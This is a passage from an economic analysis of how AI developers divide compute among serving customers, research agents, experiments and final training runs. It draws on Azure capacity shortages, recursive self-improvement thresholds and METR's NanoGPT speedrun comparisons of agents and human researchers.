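Hood also gave a rough idea of the cost. Azure revenue had grown by 39% in a year, and she said growth would have been "over 40" if Azure had received all the AI chips that came online in the second half of 2025. Each point of growth was worth less than about $255 million that quarter, because the whole division that includes Azure had revenue of about $25.5 billion a year earlier. "Over 40" is a minimum, so the true cost may have been several points. Only Microsoft can divide that cost by the number of chips to get a marginal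 figure.

The chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the order by citing lifetime value, the profit that a customer brings over all the years it stays. A chip that wins a Copilot customer may earn less this year than it would through an Azure sale, but more over five years. This is a sound reason to look beyond current revenue, but Azure customers have a lifetime value too. Computer Weekly's *Azure customers up in arms over ‘full’ UK South region* describes a company that had moved three-quarters of its staff to Azure when Microsoft refused it any more capacity. That customer may now hesitate to move anything else to Azure.

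A fixed order of priority is right only if the last chip given to Copilot earns more than it would have earned at Azure. That could stop being true as Copilot gets more chips and Azure turns away more valuable work. In practice, Microsoft seems more flexible than Hood's order suggests. One Azure customer told Computer Weekly that Microsoft was moving its own services out of the crowded British data centres to make room. Microsoft has less freedom to move chips from Azure to Copilot, because it has sold some to its largest customers for the chips' entire useful life. It can therefore mostly choose only how to use new chips and chips freed by greater efficiency.

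Microsoft's shortage of capacity lasted all year. In April it expected its own products to keep competing with Azure for capacity, and in July executives were still saying that Copilot came before Azure customers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*. *Compass Point* (Foley, 2026) notes that Azure customers were still getting error messages in October when they asked for capacity. Microsoft also turned to Amazon's cloud for extra GitHub capacity, according to Hale (2026), in *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*. The price a company pays a competitor for capacity is a good measure of what one more machine of the same kind would be worth to it, because owning that machine would save it the payment. However, much of GitHub's need may be for ordinary processors, in which case Amazon's price doesn't show what an AI chip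 is worth.

### What else a sale brings

Revenue leaves out several by-products of serving customers, including their lifetime value. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had been. Losing such a customer would cost far more than the refused sale. But most customers will put up with one refusal, so only the added risk of losing them counts. If a customer would bring in $200 of profit over the coming years, and refusing a $10 job raises the chance that they leave by two percentage points, the refusal costs an extra $4 in expected profit.

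Serving also produces records of what customers asked for and how the model responded. Customers try tasks that testers would not have thought of, and when the model fails at the same task for many of them, researchers know what to fix. A company can also train its next model on these records if the customer gives permission, but the customer may refuse. Nadella argues that businesses should keep the records of their agents' work and can use them to train their own models.

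The value of each new conversation record falls quickly as records accumulate. The first few thousand conversations with a new model probably expose more of its faults than the next million. A manager who credits every extra chip with the average value of the data per conversation will therefore overestimate the return on serving users, because the extra conversations mostly add examples of failures the company already knows about. Free users supply similar data, so the data isn't a reason to prefer paid work either.

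One harmful by-product is distillation, in which other developers use a model's answers to train their own systems. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* points out that Anthropic can earn revenue from selling those answers. Some of the revenue in the estimate may therefore come from helping competitors catch up. Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation, but its amended prospectus gives no further detail on how much revenue is involved.

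### Prices that may not last

Chip prices during the shortage can be a poor guide to later prices. A manager should use this month's price to decide whether to lend chips to research for a month, but needs an estimate of later prices to decide whether to buy chips or how to fix the split for several years. If a chip earns $5.30 an hour for one year and half of that for the next four, it averages $3.18, so using the first year's price for all five overstates its earnings by two-thirds.

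Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, which suggests that the shortage isn't over. But much more capacity is coming. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. To earn $2.08 on each of those dollars, Anthropic would need revenue of about $214 billion a year, roughly three times its third-quarter pace. When asked in July about the risk of building too much, Hood said that Microsoft could buy chips more slowly if demand changed. Nadella brought up 1873, when an American railway boom ended in a financial panic.

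Even without a general glut, a company has to lower its price to sell much more. Suppose a company uses 300 of its 1,000 units of compute for research and sells the output of the other 700 at $10 per unit. Customers would buy another 100 units at that price, but to sell more than 800, the company would have to cut the price for everyone.

| Units sold | Price | Revenue | Added by each extra unit |
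|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | $10.00 | $7,000 | |
| 800 | $10.00 | $8,000 | $10.00 |
| 900 | $9.20 | $8,280 | $2.80 |
| 1,000 | $8.50 | $8,500 | $2.20 |

Moving all 300 units of research compute to serving would gain the company $1,500, or $5 per unit. Multiplying 300 by the current price would overstate the gain as $3,000. If research is worth $4 per unit, only the first 100 units are worth moving, because each of the other 200 would bring in less than $3. Comparing the $5 average with the $4 value of research would wrongly favour moving all 300.

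The company could avoid some of this loss by offering the lower price only for a slower service, which customers in a hurry wouldn't want. If it sold the last 200 units that way at $8.50, and the other customers kept paying $10, those units would add $1,700 instead of $500. The company should then move all 300, so it needs to know how customers would respond to a cheaper, slower service before deciding how much compute to leave for research.

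## Estimating what research on models returns

A company can use its sales plans to forecast how much work its improved AI will do for customers. It is harder to estimate how much a given amount of research will improve the AI, partly because better models also help with the next round of research, which may make later improvements come sooner.

### How research effort becomes efficiency

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation in which new ideas depend on how much research people do and on how much they already know. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, with algorithmic efficiency as the measure of existing knowledge. In this section the letter A stands for algorithmic efficiency alone, and L for research effort. The improvement in a year is then

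L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here λ (lambda) measures how much discoveries increase with research effort. It is below one if, for instance, researchers duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how fast new ideas become harder to find as old ones accumulate. Dividing the improvement by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β).

Suppose that β is 0.5 and a team is raising efficiency by 50% a year. Once efficiency has quadrupled, the same team will raise it by only 25% a year. If λ is one, the company has to double its research effort to get back to 50%. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep improving at a steady rate, and studies suggest that the same is true of software and AI algorithms.

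### The core feedback loop

In Jones's model, people do the research. Once AI does some of it, better algorithms produce more capable models, and those models help to find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. Three elasticities determine what happens:

- d, the response of new improvements to existing efficiency, which is 1 − β in Jones's model.
- c, the response of a model's capability to algorithmic efficiency.
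- r, the response of new improvements to capability.

Acceleration is self-sustaining if

d + c × r > 1

The threshold is one because a growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the existing level. If efficiency rises by 1% and the yearly improvement also rises by 1%, the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate rises only if the yearly improvement rises by more than 1%.

Consider two companies, one on each side of the threshold, that both have d = 0.5 and c = 1. The first has r = 0.3, so the sum is 0.8, and the second has r = 0.7, so the sum is 1.2. Both start with efficiency growing at 50% a year.

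| Efficiency compared with the start | Yearly growth, sum of 0.8 | Yearly growth, sum of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 44% | 57% |
| 4 | 38% | 66% |
| 16 | 29% | 87% |

If the sum stayed at 1.2 permanently, efficiency would become infinite after ten years. This is not a forecast, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticities to change as AI improves. Some algorithms are close to a ceiling. For example, a program that already reaches half of the possible speed on a chip can only become twice as fast. AI may also be good at improving just one part of training. If that part accounts for half of the cost, eliminating it would only double overall efficiency. A company could therefore have a period of rapid efficiency growth that ends for these reasons, or because it runs short of people, data or compute for experiments.

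Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently derives a closely related threshold. He divides the research gain from better AI by the rate at which further progress gets harder, counting only the gain that carries through testing, training and deployment into the next model. By this measure, a company whose staff can't review the agents' work fast enough has a weaker self-improvement loop than a rival with the same model and quicker review.

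### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it so that the product of three factors must exceed one. The first factor is the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They set it at one because estimates suggest that both have roughly tripled each year. The efficiency estimate comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The effort estimate is based on growth in staff and chips at AI companies.

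A return of one means that, setting aside the feedback from AI, a company that kept its research effort 10% above plan would eventually have about 10% more algorithmic efficiency than planned. But the tripling is for the whole field. Some of any company's progress comes from ideas that others published, so the return on its own research may be lower.

The second factor uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has been associated with a rise of roughly 6.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that an increase in algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as the same proportional increase in compute.

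They have almost no direct evidence for the third factor, the extra research effort that comes with one more point on the index, so they calculate how large it would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

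The 9% comes from a different calculation, which compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

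Both figures could easily be wrong by enough to reverse the comparison. The threshold, for example, depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of that growth. Putting each into their formula, still assuming that research effort triples, gives the following thresholds.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
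|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The last of these estimates, which is from 2026 and covers more than pretraining, would put the 9% above the threshold. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster but efficiency is not, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

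The 9% is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If staff were twice as productive instead of four times, it would be about 4%. The 9% is also a gain in people's output, and research as a whole would gain less because it needs compute as well. Cunningham and colleagues estimate an input's elasticity from its share of spending, and one study they cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. On that basis, making people four times as productive adds only about 3% per point to research as a whole.

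The 9% could also be too low for recent gains, because it is an average. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing. In a note for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

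### Why research can pay below the threshold

The threshold separates progress that speeds up by itself from progress that needs more and more outside inputs. Even if progress is not accelerating, a unit of compute can earn more in research than in serving.

In the example above, the company below the threshold still makes its algorithms 16 times as efficient in about seven and a half years, compared with 12 years without any help from AI. The company above the threshold needs just over four years. The feedback is valuable in both cases, so the first company would be wrong to stop research just because its growth rate is falling. Burtsev similarly points out that more compute, money or researchers can bring rapid progress without making it self-amplifying.

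A single improvement with no feedback can also pay. Suppose a company earns $10 a year from each of its 800 serving units and moves 100 of them to research for a year, giving up $1,000 in sales. If the research makes the other 700 units 20% more productive, and customers will buy the extra work, the company earns an extra $1,400 a year from then on.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists several real improvements of this kind, including a scheduling method from Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve. Google reported in 2025 that the method recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute. A 0.7% saving on Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 would have been worth about $63 million.

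### What agents and people achieved on NanoGPT

A more direct way to measure what AI adds to research is to compare its progress on a problem with what people achieve for the same money. METR (2026) did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

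METR first estimated what people's improvements cost. Two prolific contributors said that six of their records, which gave a total speed-up of 9.8%, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and raised its estimates by 58% because the model had underestimated the hours for those six. This gave around 16 hours for each 1% speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time went on ideas that failed. The estimate leaves out time spent thinking and chatting about ideas in general, which one of the two contributors put at about 500 hours over a year, so the real cost is probably higher.

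This cost hardly changed while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's model, that would put β close to zero, meaning that ideas were not getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

METR then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each, which covered both chips and running the model, and had them start from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the results. The best two models were Opus 4.8, which achieved about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5, with about 1%.

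METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. An agent achieves more than a person for the same money below that budget and less above it. The horizons depend heavily on how much people are estimated to cost.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
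| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even $3,300 is far less than the roughly $250,000 of human work that has gone into the speedrun so far. The agents were probably wasteful, since METR gave them constant use of 32 chips and experiments made up 70–90% of most runs' cost. But METR thinks a cheaper set-up would not have raised the best speed-up much. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought them less useful for other models.

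The comparison shows who can produce an improvement more cheaply, but not what the improvement is worth. Opus 4.8's 1.5% improvement cost $10,000, or about $6,700 for each 1%, well above the human price. But if a change carried over to a training run costing $100 million, each 1% would save $1 million, so either price would be worth paying. Some speedrun ideas do carry over. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training, came from the NanoGPT project, and developers have since used it on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

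### Easy and hard improvements

If an agent beats a person with a budget of $1,000, it might seem that a company could run it ten times and get ten times the gain. Cunningham and Shetty explain why this fails by comparing research to picking apples. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the low branches. A person is slower but can reach the whole tree. The share of apples still on the tree is

h × e^(−ax − by) + (1 − h) × e^(−by)

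where h is the share within the robot's reach, x and y are the amounts spent on robots and people, and a and b are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones.

Suppose a problem has 100 possible improvements, 40 of which agents can find. For each $1,000 spent on them, agents find half of what remains of those 40, while people find a tenth of all the improvements that remain.

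| Already spent on agents | Found by the next $1,000 on agents | Found by the next $1,000 on people |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 10 |
| $1,000 | 10 | 8 |
| $2,000 | 5 | 7 |
| $3,000 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

The company should switch from agents to people after spending $2,000. The expenditure horizon is higher, between $4,000 and $5,000, because it is based on totals, and the agents' early lead doesn't disappear until spending reaches that range. A manager who kept using agents up to the horizon would overspend on them.

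A better model can find improvements that earlier models could not, so each new model brings a one-time jump, after which people resume their old rate of progress. A company that measures the gain in a model's first month and projects it forward is assuming a permanent doubling of research speed, which would be more valuable. A manager should therefore test agents on problems that earlier agents have already worked on. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that agents in March 2026 could get as far on a well-studied problem as a week of professional work would, though elsewhere they put it at a month.

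They acknowledge that the model leaves out the help AI gives people, and that a human discovery can open up new work for agents. They also expect agents to do better at work that is quick to check, such as writing prompts, than at pretraining, where it can be expensive to find out whether a change works at full scale.

### Results from newer models

METR's NanoGPT results are already dated. Its runs stopped at Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, which predicts that later models will do better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* supports this with 153 runs on a related contest. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap between the starting point and the best human record, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and the newer Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. None of the models matched the human record. Fable 5 ran for almost nine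 days and GPT-5.5 for about one, but after 24 hours Fable 5 had already closed about 41% of the gap, five times as much as GPT-5.5.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments. A model proposed experiments on one of eight AI research problems, a separate coding agent carried them out, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The study compared the model's results with the best attempt by human experts working under the same limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same result with less than half of the experts' compute, and a run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

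Their results also allow a comparison with the 15% threshold. Since December 2025, leading models' efficiency in using experiment compute has doubled with every 4.6-point rise on the Epoch index. That is a gain of about 16% a point (plausible range 8% to 25%), up from under 5% before December. However, better experiment design makes only this one research input go further. If experiment compute is two-thirds of research spending, the 16% gain is worth about 11% for research as a whole. Faster coding would add to that, so this evidence puts the leading companies closer to the threshold than the 9% figure does.

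The tasks were small, though, and had quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5 did worse than the experts instead of better, although the sample was too small to be sure of the drop. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of compute, has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, without accelerating. None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. The human experts' solutions didn't either, so perhaps the tasks didn't call for invention.

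### Why internal figures overstate the return

Anthropic's own figures are much more impressive than METR's. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the code also does work that staff would otherwise have left undone, such as cleaning up an old tool, which may be useful but doesn't bring the next model closer.

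The fourfold gain in productivity is the median answer from 130 research staff whom Anthropic polled in March 2026. They had to imagine how much they would have produced on the same projects without any AI, which is hard for people who have worked with it for a year or more. They may also have thought first of the tasks where it helps most. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller. An earlier trial measured engineers' speed and found that AI slowed them down. The models in that trial are now old, but the result is a good reason to measure the gain instead of asking staff to estimate it.

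Benchmarks can exaggerate these returns because they often start from work with obvious room for improvement. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it faster. Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026, while a skilled person would have needed four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Opus 4.8 gained 1.5% on NanoGPT, where the task is also to train a small model faster. The models differ, but the gap is probably mainly because many people had already spent two years speeding up NanoGPT. A company's most important training code is more like NanoGPT, since people have already worked on making it faster.

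The best check on these figures is the company's overall pace of progress. In its July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI and was not close to replacing the company's research staff. So an eightfold increase in code had not produced a dramatic increase in progress. By November the company was warning investors that it might soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration, so the July finding may not hold for long.

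### Skill at research and skill at other work

Faster research earns nothing until it improves the work customers buy or makes it cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which helps with other valuable work. Only narrow capability is part of the feedback loop, so the loop could pass its threshold while models improved little at tasks such as legal advice, which may need data nobody has collected.

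A company's return from research on models can shrink even as the research speeds up. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency grows by 50% in one year, 75% in the next and 100% in the third. If each 1% increase in efficiency raises the value of customers' work by 0.8% in the first year, 0.4% in the second and 0.2% in the third, customers' compounded gains for those years are 38%, 25% and 15%.

*RSI Arena* (2026) has a small example of this gap. Ten AI agents each trained models with a budget of 1,000 chip-hours. Muse Spark 1.3 used nearly all of its budget, and one model that it trained scored 66.7 in a mathematics competition where NVIDIA's comparison model scored 21.7. Yet people rated its work below that of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had used 19 chip-hours. Across the ten agents, those that used more compute did not get better ratings. (This doesn't prove that extra compute was useless to any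 one agent, since the weaker agents may have been the ones that used most.)

Narrow skill can still bring a direct return if a company uses it to cut its own costs. An agent that halves the compute needed for each answer doubles the number of answers the company's serving chips can produce, even if the answers are no better. The company can easily verify such a gain within days. Research meant to make models more capable takes longer to bring a return, which depends on how much of the gain carries over to customers' work.

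A company should therefore estimate the two returns separately. For cost-cutting research, it can count the chip-hours saved. For research on capability, it could randomly assign similar research teams to an old model or a new one and compare how many of their improvements hold up when someone else tests them. It would then have to try those improvements on a sample of real customer tasks, because a team can double its output of algorithmic improvements without adding anything customers would pay for.

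## Dividing research compute among agents, experiments and training

A company must divide its research compute among AI agents, experiments and the final training runs of the models it releases.

Compute is best split so that the last unit adds the same value in each use. Suppose the last unit given to agents raises the value of the next model by $3, while the last unit given to experiments raises it by $5. Moving one unit from agents to experiments then gains about $2. The company should keep moving compute until the two values are equal, which normally happens because each extra experiment adds less than the one before.

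Each training run needs a large block of compute, so the company has to compare whole runs of different sizes. Training runs also come after most of the experiments. The company should therefore plan the split over the months it takes to develop a model, and it may be sensible to use every chip for training for a week.

### Whether agents can replace experiments

The right split between agents and experiments depends on how far one can replace the other. In one extreme case, neither can replace the other, because every idea needs a test and every test needs an idea. Research output is then min(A × agents, experiments), where A is the number of ideas that agents produce per unit of compute.

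The company has 100 units of research compute. If A is 1, the best split is 50 units for agents and 50 for experiments, and output is 50. If better models raise A to 4, the best split is 20 for agents and 80 for experiments, and output is 80. The agents are four times as productive, but research output rises by only 60%. However good the agents become, output never passes 100, because the company can't run more than 100 units of experiments.

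At the other extreme, agents can work out an experiment's result by reasoning alone. Output is then A × agents + experiments. At A = 1 the split makes no difference, but at A = 4 the company should give all its research compute to agents, and output has no ceiling.

In a middle case, output is the square root of A × agents × experiments. Increasing only the agents or only the experiments still raises output, but each addition raises it by less than the last.

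| A | No replacement: agents, experiments | Output | Middle case: agents, experiments | Output | Full replacement: agents, experiments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 50 | 50 | 50, 50 | 50 | any split | 100 |
| 4 | 20, 80 | 80 | 50, 50 | 100 | 100, 0 | 400 |
| 9 | 10, 90 | 90 | 50, 50 | 150 | 100, 0 | 900 |

So the same improvement in agents could be a reason to give them less compute, the same amount or all of it.

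Economists describe these cases with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. It is zero when neither input can replace the other, one in the middle case and infinite when either can fully replace the other. Economists call inputs complements if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

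People can limit research in the same way as experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit for the case where AI can do only a share α of research tasks and σ, here between tasks, is below one. With L units of human labour and unlimited compute, research capacity can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0.5 and AI can do half of the tasks, a company with unlimited compute could do at most four times as much research as its staff could do alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is 100 times as much.

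### What company spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research from how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when people still did nearly all the thinking.

Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute. But researchers may have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's biggest, which have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate based on the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. This estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically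 indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

The two estimates disagree because the price of a computation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Suppose a company doubles its compute spending per researcher while wages stay the same and the price of a computation halves. It then gets four times as much compute per researcher at half the price, so compute and labour look like substitutes. But if its largest model now takes eight times as much compute to train, the company can afford only half as many near-frontier experiments per researcher, each at four times the old price. The number of experiments has fallen by much less than their price has risen, so it looks as though the company can't easily replace experiments with people.

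Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had a reported ratio of research to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed the same ratio of one to three for every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 would make compute and labour complements.

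The best split depends heavily on σ, which is uncertain. If agents and experiments should get equal shares of compute at A = 1, the best ratio of experiment compute to agent compute is A^(1 − σ). At A = 4, experiments would then get 10 out of 100 units if σ is 2.58, and 80 if σ is zero.

Some researchers assume a value. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which experiment compute is the only effective research input. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill consider a baseline in which σ is one and compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort. In that case, if agents did all the researchers' work, they should get a third of the budget however productive they became, and making them eight times as productive would double research output.

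Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. A company could do this with its own teams, varying both the total compute and its split between agents and experiments. A few months of results would probably be more useful to it than a better estimate from other companies' accounts.

### Smaller experiments

The research organisation Forethought argues that agents could save a lot of experiment compute. Its paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts by calculating how much faster AI software could improve with unlimited research labour and no extra compute, giving labour and compute equal weight.

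| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fastest possible progress compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply limits of roughly 2 to 100 times. Forethought considers a limit below 10 times implausible for AI, because a company with abundant agents could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early. Forethought bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and calls its work a rough research note.

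More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments with the same chips. If efficiency doubles, it can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. In the illustration with 100 units, this would raise the ceiling itself.

A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that the compute they need doesn't fall because the frontier keeps moving. Forethought answers that the world has been able to run fewer of these experiments over the past ten years, since training runs have grown faster than the supply of compute. If such experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Forethought thinks it hasn't. However, the number of researchers and their skill grew over the same period, which could have hidden some of the effect of running fewer experiments.

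Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, says a key disagreement is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. The record so far gives some support to those who doubt that they do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more at larger scale. These were the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer that language models now use, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite related estimates that pretraining efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

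A team that tested such a change at only one small size would underrate it. The team might do better to test at several small sizes and see whether the benefit grows, which takes far less compute than a near-frontier run. How well this works depends on the skill of whoever interprets the results, so better agents could reduce the need for large experiments but not remove it.

### Better choice of experiments

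A company can also save compute by choosing more carefully which of its agents' ideas to test, since agents usually have more ideas than it has compute to test. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes a system that judges an agent's proposed solutions before they are run. Some versions do a small pilot experiment first. Agents using the best version took about 15 hours to match the results an unguided agent reached in 24. *PrimeScientist* (2026) reports better results with fewer research attempts on a set of code-optimisation tasks, within a budget that included the agents' planning.

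Agents also use compute to think. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5 keep thinking during each experiment until it had generated 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the experiment ended. It needed about 28% less experiment compute to reach the same result, although the margin of error includes no saving. The total cost of a run rose by 53%.

The extra thinking cost roughly $140 but saved only about $28, because a full run used one chip for 40 hours at $2.50 an hour, or $100, and the thinking cut that by 28%. If the same thinking had saved 28% of the time on 100 chips, it would have saved about $2,800. A company should therefore let agents think for much longer before a large experiment than before a small one.

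The savings will be larger if agents can predict results well enough to skip some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. They used as a baseline the naive guess that a score would be the same as last time. The best models closed about half the gap between the baseline's accuracy and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

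Agents can also save compute by not repeating experiments when they should. The strongest human experts in the study began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A company that counted only experiments would record this as a saving, even if some of the improvements later turned out to be due to chance.

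### How much goes to final training runs

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to agents. Outsiders can more easily estimate the cost of final training runs, because some companies publish details of their models. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies for Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

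| Company | Period of research spending | Final runs as a share of research compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

The remainder includes experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that the companies never released. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the number of operations in each final run and converted it to dollars using assumptions about chip prices and how busy the chips were. They matched the spending to models released about a quarter later, since companies pay for research before a model comes out.

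The MiniMax figure depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost. Its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be 12.2% (range 6.4% to 23.5%), which is too low because the research total still includes work on Hailuo. The figures measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

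These are averages, so a company can't use them to decide whether its next unit of compute should go to a larger final run. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that a company behind the frontier can copy what worked for others and experiment less, but Z.ai's share doesn't.

The best size for a final training run can fall, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 shows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to better post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model for particular skills such as reasoning. In a rough illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, a model could match GPT-4.5's performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

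OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't because this would have taken more experiments than it had the compute or time to run, while it was under pressure from competitors to release something. If so, the shortage of experiments limited how much OpenAI could usefully spend on training. A company in that position should move compute from the final run to experiments until it knows how to use a larger run.

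### Training a model longer or spending more on each use

The size of the final training run also affects how much compute the model needs in use. A company can train a smaller model on much more data than usual, which takes more compute in training but less for each answer. It can also use less compute in training and have the model reason for longer, or try a task several times and keep the best result.

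*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) compared several such techniques and found, as a rule of thumb, that each can cut one kind of compute about tenfold if the other increases somewhat more than tenfold. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* simplifies this to an even trade. A company that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could then offer the same quality with 10 units of each, for a total of 20 instead of 101. With an even trade, the total is lowest when the two amounts are equal.

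The best split changes if the trade isn't even. When multiplying training compute by 10^β divides inference compute by 10^α, training should get a share of α / (α + β). For example, if ten times as much training cuts inference compute by a factor of 100, training should get two-thirds. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that training a smaller model on more data takes up to 16 times the training compute for a fivefold cut in inference. At that rate, training's share would be 37%.

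A company trains a model once but runs inference for every task, so the best training budget depends on how many tasks the company expects the model to do. Suppose, for example, that doubling the training compute halves the inference compute needed per task, so that a million tasks take 100/T units of inference after T units of training.

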